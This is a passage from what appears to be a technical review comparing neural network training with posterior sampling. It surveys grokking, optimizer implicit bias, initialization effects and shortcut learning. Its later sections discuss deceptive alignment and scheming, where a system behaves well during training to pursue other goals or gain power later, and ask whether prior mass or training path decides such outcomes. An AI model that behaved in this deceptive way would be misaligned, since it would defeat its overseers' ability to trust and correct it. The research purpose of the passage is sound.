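| 5,000 | 0.000001 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

Boursier and colleagues also tested the idea on a 20 by 20 matrix of rank three with half of its entries visible. The training loss fell to almost zero at about $t=1$, when the learned matrix still had many large singular values. From about $t=100$, all but three shrank, and by $t=10{,}000$ the model had recovered the true matrix.

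The theorem describes only the path of the weights. It doesn't guarantee that a smaller norm reduces test error, and it excludes classification problems in which the weights grow forever. Researchers also dispute how much the norm matters. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay, and the norm increased during training. WanD generalized with a norm of about 175, while AdamW in the same study showed almost no delay when its norm was fixed at 30. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization remains unclear.

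Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't happen in regression without weight decay, but Kumar and colleagues report such a case with their quadratic target. This may be because training in that example hadn't quite finished. Once the loss is exactly zero, the gradient is zero too, and only weight decay or noise can move the weights. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect, so a small error remained to drive the feature learning.

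The two-weight example has the opposite implication for the sampling theory from the transformers. Suppose both starting weights come from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10. Fitting the data without weight decay sets $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ as drawn, which is exactly a draw from the posterior. Weight decay then moves $w_2$ towards zero, which is the most probable single value, but only about 0.5% of posterior draws have a $w_2$ as close to zero as the model at $t=5{,}000$. The same pattern holds for any linear regression that starts from such a prior. In these models, the early solution, which generalizes badly, is the posterior sample, and further training improves generalization by moving the weights away from typical posterior samples.

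### Grokking without feature learning

The two-weight model has no hidden features to learn, so delayed generalization alone doesn't prove that a network learned features. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves all the stages of grokking for linear regression with weight decay: an early fit, a long period of poor test performance, and then good generalization. The proof covers any target that is linear in some fixed set of features.

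*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) solves a linear model in which the sudden jump in test accuracy can be an artefact of how one measures accuracy. In the two-weight example, the test error falls smoothly. But if an answer counts as correct only when it is within 0.1 of the true value, accuracy on the test input jumps from 0 to 100% at about $t=4{,}600$.

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian-process models. The linear case needed an unusual set-up, with two training points, three useless inputs and starting weights that strongly favoured the useless inputs. One of the Gaussian-process models learned the parity of three bits despite 37 irrelevant inputs. Training adjusted its kernel's scale settings to the labels, so the model could change its measure of similarity in a limited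 way. In both kinds of model, the delay disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the term that penalizes complexity.

These results are not evidence for or against the claim that neural networks sample from the posterior. They weaken any argument that delayed generalization implies a change of features, and that this change implies a departure from the NNGP. The measured changes in the tangent kernel are much better evidence of such a departure.

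### Two networks with perfect accuracy

In the two-weight model, weight decay removes a component that the data don't constrain, while a posterior draw leaves it random. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two transformers that had both learned addition modulo 67 perfectly. One was trained with AdamW, and the other was drawn with the Wang-Landau sampler, so it was typical of the networks that take up the most volume at its training loss. Each had about 215,000 weights with a total norm of 30.

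They then trained each network on the original training sums plus 500 new examples, until it had memorized everything. The new examples used separate symbols, and their labels were either random or followed a rule. The table shows each network's accuracy on the original test sums afterwards, averaged over ten random seeds.

| New examples | AdamW network | High-volume network |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | about 75% | about 95% |
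| $x^2+y$ modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| $x+y$ modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

Both networks still fitted all the original training sums, so accuracy fell only on the test sums. The weights of the high-volume network mostly moved further during this training, which fits the idea that it had more room to move without losing what it had learned.

The two networks also had very different weights. *The Grokked Illusion* measures a matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it acts substantially. One of the attention matrices had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the high-volume one. A 128 by 128 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, the same size as these, would have an effective rank of about 103. So the high-volume network's matrix was almost as spread out as a random one, as one would expect if the task constrains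 it only weakly.

Before the new training, both networks gave the right answer to every sum, so they computed the same function by Mingard and colleagues' definition. The experiment is compatible with the claim that training and sampling find the same functions. It is evidence against the stronger claim that training samples weights from the posterior, and the difference between the networks affected what each did after further training. However, the experiment used only one starting network of each kind. The AdamW network also started with a lower training loss, about 0.14 compared with 0.37, so volume may not explain the whole difference.

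## Experiments that change the optimizer or the starting point and keep the data

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimizer or on where a particular run starts. So if two optimizers train the same network on the same data to the same loss and return different functions, at least one of them isn't sampling from the posterior. This test doesn't require computing the posterior, but it can't show by itself which optimizer departs from the posterior.

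Two draws from the same posterior usually differ, so the comparison has to use frequencies over many runs. If two optimizers' frequencies for some answer differ by 20 percentage points, at least one of them is 10 points or more from the posterior frequency.

### A disagreement after two training points

Suppose a linear classifier with two weights has to label $(2,1)$ positive and $(-2,-1)$ negative. Both examples have the same margin, $2w_1+w_2$, and the logistic loss depends only on that margin, so gradient descent from zero weights moves along $(2,1)$. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every weight by the same amount, so it moves along $(1,1)$. Sign descent is a simple stand-in for Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size.

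The two classifiers have the same margin, 5, and the same loss, about 0.007, at weights $(2,1)$ and $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$. On the new input $(1,-1.5)$, the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs about $-0.83$, so they give it opposite labels. Further training increases the magnitude of both outputs without changing their signs.

When Guess and Check draws weights in a uniformly random direction, 54% of its fits label this input positive. When it draws standard Gaussian weights and accepts only those with essentially the same loss as the trained classifiers, 61% do. Gradient descent always labels the input positive and sign descent never does, so neither optimizer samples from the posterior here.

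### How an optimizer's geometry determines its margin

Both methods are cases of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. They differ in how they measure size. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, studied linear classifiers on data that such a classifier can separate. They proved that if the step size is measured by a norm $\|\cdot\|$ and shrinks suitably over time, training approaches the largest possible margin for that same norm:

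$$\max_{\|W\|\le 1}\ \min_i\ \text{margin}_i(W).$$

| Method | Norm that measures the step |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length |
| Sign descent | largest change in any single weight |
| Spectral descent, idealized Muon | largest singular value of the change |

In the two-point example, $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ has the largest margin among weight vectors of length 1. If instead no weight may exceed 1, $(1,1)$ has the largest margin. Fan and colleagues proved that Adam without its stability constant (a tiny number that prevents division by zero) has the same limit as sign descent.

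Muon is a newer optimizer that developers now use for some large language models. It writes the gradient of a layer's weight matrix, usually averaged over recent steps, as a sum of rank-one pieces and gives every piece the same size. With a single training example whose input is the matrix $\text{diag}(2,1)$, gradient descent from zero learns weights proportional to that matrix, while idealized Muon learns weights proportional to the identity matrix.

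The version that people run is approximate. It divides the gradient by its norm plus a stability constant, $10^{-7}$ by default, and then applies five rounds of a polynomial that pushes the singular values roughly towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that, in linear classification with small enough steps, this version ends at the same margin as gradient descent. As the loss falls, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the division no longer normalizes it and the polynomial multiplies a tiny input by a fixed number. The update becomes proportional to the gradient, and the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path.

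With the default constant, this change can't begin until the gradient's norm has fallen to around $10^{-7}$, which few practical training runs reach. Fan and colleagues saw Adam switch margins in the same way in experiments, but they say this takes unrealistically long with a constant of the usual small size. So the final limit may be a poor guide to a network whose training stops earlier. Even without the constant, five rounds of Muon's usual polynomial don't give the idealized result. In Wu and colleagues' example, the ratio of the two diagonal weights is then between 0.56 and 0.75, compared with 1 for idealized Muon and 2 for gradient descent.

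These theorems identify an optimizer's preference in a model where no hidden features can change during training. The constant-odds test already ruled out a fixed prior for gradient descent in linear classification, and swapping the optimizer shows that a description of one optimizer's preference won't fit the others.

### Simple features and complex ones

In networks with hidden units, the optimizer's geometry also affects which features training learns first. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a feature with a weak signal grows slowly. Sign descent moves a weight equally far whether the signal is weak or strong.

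*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with sign descent and Adam on two-layer ReLU networks. In its data, one class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary does better. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which gives the straight line. Under sign descent, many units end up diagonal, which gives a bent boundary. In an experiment with 5,000 examples, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points above gradient descent's at comparable training loss.

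The gap was much larger when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. The table shows three of these experiments. In the first, a coloured patch indicates the digit class during training, and the test images have the colours swapped. In the second, each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determines the label, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time, so the worst group consists of images where the digit doesn't match. In the third, the label is the sign of a staircase function of eight bits, and another bit is strongly correlated with the label.

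| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, test accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and vehicle, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Same networks, after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Staircase with a correlated bit, test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The staircase result is the best evidence of divergence, because Vasudeva and colleagues compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached. Refitting the last layer of those networks showed that Adam's hidden features contained more information about the staircase and less about the misleading bit.

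The strength of a shortcut can determine whether SGD or Muon generalizes better. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on images without the pixel. SGD's best accuracy was higher than Muon's when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD learning the stronger feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel, whereas Muon learns both at once.

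In the matrix factorization model from earlier, gradient descent learns the large pieces long before the small ones, but spectral descent, a simplified Muon, moves every piece of both factors at the same speed. From a tiny start, a piece with target size $s$ grows as $\sigma = t^2$ and reaches its target at $t = \sqrt s$. A piece of size 0.1 is complete at $t=0.32$ and a piece of size 1 at $t=1$. The learned matrix is never close to rank one, so spectral descent lacks the bias toward low rank that gradient descent gets from learning the pieces in order of size.

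### A case where only SGD finds the shared rule

Dragutinović and colleagues show the harm this loss can do, using a linear network with seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network must turn each number into the same target vector for every source and channel. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. All combinations pass through a shared hidden layer of 64 by 64 weights, which is large enough to memorize the 14 training combinations separately.

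Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the training combinations perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs on the 35 combinations left out of training, and its hidden layer had a rank of about four, the number of dimensions the task needs. The network trained with spectral descent got those combinations wrong, and its hidden layer had a much higher rank.

The 49 combinations stack into one large matrix of rank four with most of its blocks hidden, so this is a matrix completion problem. The theorem by Alexander and colleagues implies that in a wide enough network of this kind, Guess and Check would do no better on the hidden blocks than a draw that ignored the data. The theorem is only a rough guide at 64 units, but it suggests that SGD is the optimizer that departs from the posterior, because it finds a function that random sampling would almost never return. Spectral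 descent generalizes poorly, which is closer to what sampling would give, although it may fail in a different way.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found the contrast in a small transformer. They trained it to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ or $-3$, then tested it on steps of $-2$. When trained with SGD, it continued these sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly.

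### Language models and learned representations

The evidence from larger models mostly favours Muon, but the comparisons are less tightly controlled. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained two image networks, as well as GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text. They gave each optimizer the same training budget and tuned its learning rate separately. The GPT-2 models trained with Muon were better than those trained with Adam at predicting the next token in text with artificial typing errors, and they did better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions.

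Ruan and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the hidden states. Averaged over the layers, it was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam in the smaller GPT-2. In an image transformer it was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam.

Muon usually trains faster, so it can reach a lower training loss on an equal budget, and some of its advantage could come from that. Ruan and colleagues address this only in theory, with a one-layer classifier whose classes fall into groups. Each input has one component that it shares with its group and one of its own. If the components are equally strong and there are ten classes per group, the initial gradient is about 3.3 times as strong in the directions that separate groups as in those that separate classes within a group. Muon removes this imbalance. As the numbers of groups and classes grow, its average margin at any given training loss is provably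 larger than Adam's, and also larger than gradient descent's unless the loss is extremely small.

Rare classes raise the same difficulty. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kunstner and others, which found that SGD deteriorates when rare classes make up a significant part of the data, while Adam is less sensitive. That finding is about how well the optimizers reduce the training loss, so it doesn't compare functions that fit equally well. Muon may also have a drawback in language models. Dragutinović and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

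Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that an architecture determines which functions a network can express, while the optimizer limits which of them training can reach. In one experiment, they trained a small network on three versions of the handwritten digits task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how the weights interact, and started all three from identical weights in each of ten trials. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their hidden features had a lower effective rank.

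One matrix-based optimizer lowered the rank in this experiment, while another raised it in the GPT-2 models. The networks and tasks differ too much to tell why. A difference in rank also doesn't prove a difference in function, as the comparison between AdamW and high-volume networks showed.

Pascanu and colleagues note, as an objection to their own position, that a change of optimizer can often be rewritten as a change to the network. Suppose we replace each weight $\theta$ with $\varphi|\varphi|$ and train $\varphi$ by gradient descent. Weights near zero then hardly move, which favours solutions with many tiny weights. With small steps, $\theta$ follows the same path as it would if the network were unchanged and the optimizer multiplied each gradient by $4|\theta|$.

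But the two descriptions have different priors. If $\varphi$ is a standard Gaussian, $\theta$ falls within 0.01 of zero about 8% of the time, compared with 0.8% if $\theta$ is a standard Gaussian. The same training path could therefore match the posterior under one description and not the other. Swapping optimizers tests whether both methods sample from one particular prior, but doesn't show whether each has its own.

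### Equal errors, different predictions

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast the volatility of US stocks. They trained each combination of network and optimizer 13 times and compared the predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. For 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, the test errors showed no statistically significant difference.

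To compare the functions, they divided the typical distance between the predictions of two optimizers by the typical distance between repeated runs of the same optimizer. If both optimizers returned the same functions with the same frequencies, this ratio would be 1. The ratio for Adam and Muon was above 1 for every kind of network tested.

| Network | Ratio for Adam and Muon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
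| Fully connected | 2.08 | 1.81 to 2.39 |
| Convolutional | 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.48 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 1.39 | 1.24 to 1.56 |
| Transformer | 1.13 | 1.04 to 1.22 |

For Adam and SGD on the LSTM, the interval included 1, so that comparison found no clear difference.

Cortesi and colleagues also started pairs of optimizers from identical weights and gave them the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimizers' predictions ended up 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of either optimizer. The choice of optimizer therefore matters for an individual run. The ratios in the table are more relevant to the sampling theory, because two optimizers could reach different functions from the same starting weights and still match in how often they produce each function overall.

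Because of these differences, portfolios built by ranking stocks on the forecasts required amounts of trading that varied by up to 58%, although their risk-adjusted returns before trading costs were similar. The study is weaker evidence about posteriors, because it matched the models on test error instead of training loss and tuned weight decay separately for each optimizer. Weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior on the weights, so the posterior itself may have differed between optimizers.

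### Starting from a network that has memorized noise

Changing the starting point tests whether SGD explores all the weights that fit the data. If a sampler runs for long enough, its results don't depend on where it started. So if a deliberately bad start changes SGD's result, SGD isn't exploring all of those weights.

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) trained image networks to memorize random labels, then continued training on the correct labels. Plain SGD fit the correct labels perfectly but had poor test accuracy, although it finds much better solutions from an ordinary random start. They tested four architectures on data that included a set of 90,000 small photographs and a subset of ImageNet with about 123,000 images. Building the bad start requires only unlabeled images.

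The experiment shows that SGD can reach solutions that fit the data but generalize badly. It doesn't measure their volume, and the volume hypothesis allows bad solutions as long as they are rare. It also provides little evidence about ordinary training, because the usual starting distribution would almost never produce a network that has memorized random labels.

SGD did escape the bad start when Liu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights and trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. They conclude that regularization affects the search as well as the ranking of the solutions. But both additions also change the posterior that a sampler would target, because the penalty changes the prior and the altered images add data.

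### How long training remembers the initial scale

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested a milder change by multiplying the random starting weights of image networks by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across those scales. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, their main nine-layer network reached a training accuracy above 99.5% at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest.

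| Training recipe | Spread with batches of 16 | Spread with batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, squared-weight penalty of 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Muon and AdamW had spreads similar to Adam's with batches of 128. Training with SGD at the low learning rate for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged.

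These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before it by a positive number therefore hardly changes the function, and scaling the last layer only rescales the outputs. As with the output scale in the grokking experiments, the posterior that Guess and Check samples from should therefore be nearly the same at every scale. Since SGD's average accuracy varies by 26.5 points across scales, it would then differ from the posterior's by at least 13 points at some scale. The argument is approximate because the networks didn't all fit every training example, and because Das and colleagues selected the stage of training with the lowest validation loss.

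Normalization also helps explain why the initial scale affects SGD so much. If the weights are 25 times as large, their gradient is 25 times smaller, so an SGD step rotates them by an angle about 625 times smaller. Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so with Adam the angle is only about 25 times smaller.

Das and colleagues use a model with two weights $a$ and $b$ and output $abx$ to study how long the starting point keeps affecting the result. With very small steps and no penalty, $a^2-b^2$ never changes, as in matrix factorization, so the final weights depend on the starting weights no matter how long training lasts. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks this quantity like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the learning rate added up over all steps. The image networks followed the same pattern. With batches of 128, the spread was 17.4 points when $\lambda t$ was about 0.94 and less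 than one point when it was about 4.7.

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the parameter-function map. Their experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the initialization scale they varied hardly affects the prior over functions. Training can therefore remove the scale's effect and still keep the prior's preference for simplicity. The results of a perfect posterior sampler wouldn't depend on the scale either. The evidence against sampling applies to SGD with a low learning rate and no penalty, whose results do depend on the scale.

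### How much survives careful tuning

Das and colleagues chose a low learning rate to expose the effect of the starting point, and their recipe is poorly suited to getting good accuracy. With a standard recipe, which combines a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and altered images, the spread across scales was 0.0 points and the test accuracy was 94.2%. Optimizer comparisons can likewise show a large difference when one method is tuned better than the other.

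Well-tuned optimizers often reach similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The differences were tiny for the stock forecasts and the Gaussian clusters, and in Ruan and colleagues' tests on blurred images, a convolutional network did slightly better with SGD than with Muon. The largest gaps come from tests that break a pattern in the training data, such as the swapped colours or the unseen combinations of source and channel. This fits the agreement Mingard and colleagues found in 2020, because they compared functions on 100 test images from the same source as the training images. Two optimizers can agree on nearly all such images and still disagree on kinds of input that the training set doesn't contain.

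Apparent differences may also come from when training stops. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. In its controlled tasks, this removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but the effect of Adam's scaling of individual weights remained. However, the paper measured how training distributes its updates over the weights, not whether the final functions differ.

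Weight decay can't explain every difference either. In the experiments on initial scale, Adam without weight decay lost its dependence on the starting point about as well as AdamW with weight decay. The differences in the staircase and routing comparisons are even harder to attribute to an unequal fit, since Vasudeva and colleagues matched the training loss in one and both optimizers fit the data perfectly in the other. But both tasks are artificial, and neither study drew samples from the posterior of the same network.

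## What the differences mean for predicting which objective a system learns

Differences between training methods are largest on inputs that break a pattern in the training data. Those inputs also show which objective a trained system has learned. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), an edited talk, gives an example from a simple video game. Researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, to train an agent to collect a coin. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, so going right and getting the coin required the same moves during training. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

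A learned objective here is a pattern of behaviour that the training data do not determine. Objectives $A$ and $B$ are sets of functions that are all correct on every training input, but the two sets give different outputs on some other inputs. An objective's prior mass is the total prior mass of its functions.

This definition refers only to behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024) defend a similar view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, treating talk of goals as a way of categorizing what a system does. Other writers care about the motive behind the behaviour, because several different motives can earn a high reward in training, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out. Two such motives count as different objectives here only if they would produce different outputs on some input.

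### Predicting the winner from prior mass

Since $A$ and $B$ both fit the training set, their posterior odds equal their prior odds. Using those odds to predict the result of training requires an assumption about the optimizer. As in the formula by Scherlis and Belrose, the log odds of $A$ over $B$ after training are the log prior odds plus a term $\Delta$ for the effect of training. We measure $\Delta$ in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds, and a positive $\Delta$ favours $A$. Exact posterior sampling would make $\Delta$ zero, but the prior odds still predict which of the two is more likely if $\Delta$ is too small to reverse them.

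Comparing prior mass is different from counting objectives. Belrose and Pope show the problem with counting through the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. More than $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions fit those examples, and almost all of them are wrong on other inputs. If every function were equally likely, the network would practically never generalize. They are criticizing an argument, discussed in Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, that training may well produce a schemer (a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later) because so many different goals would lead a system to scheme.

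One commenter replied that a simple function is produced by more weight settings than a complex one, so a proper count has to weight each function by the number of settings that produce it. The count then becomes a comparison of prior mass, which is compatible with good generalization. Commenters who accepted this correction still disagreed about whether the unwanted objectives have more mass, and nobody offered a measurement. Even a correct weighted count would predict the result of training only if $\Delta$ is small.

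### How training could overturn a lead of 10 bits

Suppose $A$ has 1,000 times the prior mass of $B$, a lead of about 10 bits, and no other objective fits the data. Guess and Check then returns $A$ about 99.9% of the time. Training returns $B$ more often than $A$ only if $\Delta$ is below about $-10$.

In the 2020 experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the leading functions' probabilities under training and under the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. If training made $A$ ten times less likely than the posterior does and $B$ ten times more likely, the odds would shift by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. Odds of 1,000 to one in favor of $A$ would fall to ten to one, and odds of 50 to one in favor of $A$ would become two to one in favor of $B$. Each known form of divergence between training and the posterior could produce a larger shift.

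One possibility is that gradient descent can learn $B$ in steps. Let $A$ be the product of three bits out of 50, and let $B$ be the sign of a staircase function of three other bits. The training set contains only inputs on which the two agree. If the conjectured learning times carry over to these inputs, SGD needs about 2,500 steps for $A$ and 50 for $B$. $B$ therefore fits the labels first, which removes most of the error that would have taught the network $A$. A 50-fold difference in learning time can overturn a 1,000-fold difference in prior mass, because the faster objective wins nearly every run. (The lead for $A$ is an assumption. In an ordinary network, the staircase may well have more prior mass.)

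$A$ could also give no useful gradient early in training, as with a parity of many bits. In small recurrent networks, randomly guessing weights quickly finds a solution that computes the parity of a long sequence, but gradient training struggles to find one. If some simpler feature of the sequences also matched every label, gradient training would probably learn that feature, even if it had only a thousandth of parity's prior mass.

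The optimizer could also favour the features that $B$ uses. Suppose SGD ends at $A$ in 90% of runs and Adam in 10%. Their odds then differ by a factor of 81, or 6.3 bits. Without the prior odds, we can conclude only that $|\Delta|$ is at least 3.2 bits for at least one of the optimizers. If the prior odds favour $A$ by 10 bits, $\Delta$ would be about $-6.8$ for SGD and $-13.2$ for Adam. SGD would then be far from the posterior, even though it usually ends at $A$, as the posterior predicts.

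Testing the prediction requires a list of inputs on which the objectives differ, the frequency of each objective over many training runs, and its frequency in the posterior at the same training loss. The posterior frequency is the hardest to get. The volume estimate for Pythia 31M is about 1.2 billion bits, and such estimates can be wrong by far more than 10 bits. In a small network, it is more practical to draw posterior samples and count how many follow each objective.

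The number of training runs needed depends on the result. Ten runs can reveal a large divergence, because if $B$'s true share were 0.1%, the chance of $B$ appearing three times in ten runs would be about one in eight million. Showing with 95% confidence that $B$'s share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no $B$.

### Does volume decide, or the path?

Hubinger describes two possibilities. With low path dependence, similar training runs end at essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on. With high path dependence, runs can end at very different solutions, and predicting the result requires reasoning about the course of training. He cites grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same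 data, and the large differences between repeated reinforcement learning runs. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

The answer affects how he assesses deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. If path dependence is low, he mainly asks whether deceptive or honest systems are simpler. If it is high, he asks how many changes lead to each kind of system and how much each change improves performance. He argues that a system starts with rough stand-ins for the intended goal, and that refining them helps less and less. Gradient descent would therefore also improve the system's knowledge of the world, including its own training, before it had perfected the stand-ins. He bases this on which changes should improve performance, and doesn't measure any training paths.

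In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) divide path dependence into several properties, including how much repeated training runs differ, whether a half-trained network predicts the final one, whether the effects of early interventions last, and whether a fixed formula can rank the possible final solutions. They suspect these properties tend to occur together but say they have no proof, and they remain mostly agnostic about how much path dependence real training has.

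If the posterior gave objective $A$ a probability of 60% and objective $B$ 40%, a perfect posterior sampler would often return different objectives on different runs, even though a fixed formula described the odds exactly. Differences between random seeds, including those in the BERT and reinforcement learning examples, are therefore compatible with the view that volume determines the odds.

A commenter on the post offered better evidence that the path matters, using an online demonstration of a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights for about the first 100 steps led to a different decision boundary from the one reached without the penalty, and that boundary remained for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. The commenter argued that even if all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts led to the same result, a simple early intervention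 could supply the roughly 50 bits needed to change it. Another commenter agreed that this was probably possible but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference to runs from ordinary starts.

They disagree partly about what to predict. Prior mass might predict the result of an ordinary run but fail to do so after an early change to the training procedure. Developers usually train language models in stages, with different data and losses, so each later stage starts from weights that no ordinary random draw would produce.

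Neither view is established for large models. Nobody can sample their full posteriors, and repeating their training many times would cost too much. One commenter pointed out that path dependence may differ between training processes, and that low path dependence is hard to prove because it requires two models to behave alike on practically every input. The best reason to keep trying to predict learned objectives is that some preferences in small networks are very regular.

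### Which cue or rule networks adopt

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on images in which these cues pointed to different labels. A fully connected network and a transformer classified by colour almost every time. A convolutional network also relied most on colour, but used some of the other cues. The ranking of the cues varied little over ten random starts. They trained the transformer with SGD and the other two networks with Adam, so the reliance on colour didn't depend on a single optimizer.

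Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity. A convolutional network needed about 1,200 parameters to fit the labels from colour alone, 4,600 from size and 17,600 from shape. For orientation, even 273,000 weren't enough. They conclude that solutions based on simple cues take up more of weight space.

But their measurements don't separate prior mass from ease of training. To compare volumes, they disturbed the weights of a trained network, retrained it and checked whether it returned to the same cue. This measures basins of attraction, which depend on the optimizer. The complexity figures also come from trained networks, so a cue that gradient descent finds hard to learn would look complex even if it had a short description.

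Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found much more variation between runs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both conditions, so the networks could learn either a counting rule or a nesting rule. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but weren't properly nested.

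Li and colleagues varied the depth, the number of attention heads and the weight decay. For each combination, they used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data, but their results on the ambiguous strings depended strongly on depth.

| Layers | Networks | Followed the counting rule perfectly | Followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of strings | Judged by the first bracket |
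|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

The remaining networks did not apply either rule consistently. Starting weights and data order had similar effects, and changing only one of them could shift the share of ambiguous strings classified using the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points. Weight decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers but nesting in those with two, so no single rule was the simplest for every architecture.

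These results don't show that gradient descent diverges from the posterior. Depth changes the network's prior, weight decay acts like a change of prior, and different seeds can produce different results under sampling too. Li and colleagues didn't swap optimizers or draw posterior samples. Vasudeva and colleagues did swap optimizers on the staircase task with a misleading bit, but that bit was only correlated with the label, so the staircase rule and the rule based on the bit didn't fit the training data equally well.

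The 18 networks that judged by the first bracket are the best evidence of a path effect. That rule mislabels about half of the negative training examples, so the networks must have used something else on ordinary strings. Many one-layer networks seemed to use the rule on ambiguous strings at some stage of training, but only networks without weight decay kept it to the end, and 18 out of 30 of those did. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training. Posterior samples of the same network might show a similar mixture of rules, but nobody has checked.

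In a second task, 79 transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. All the networks were perfect on ordinary sentences, but they split into two groups on sentences for which the rules gave different results.

### Goals in reinforcement learning

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a small maze. In their first experiment, they rewarded 100 agents for reaching a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow things. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

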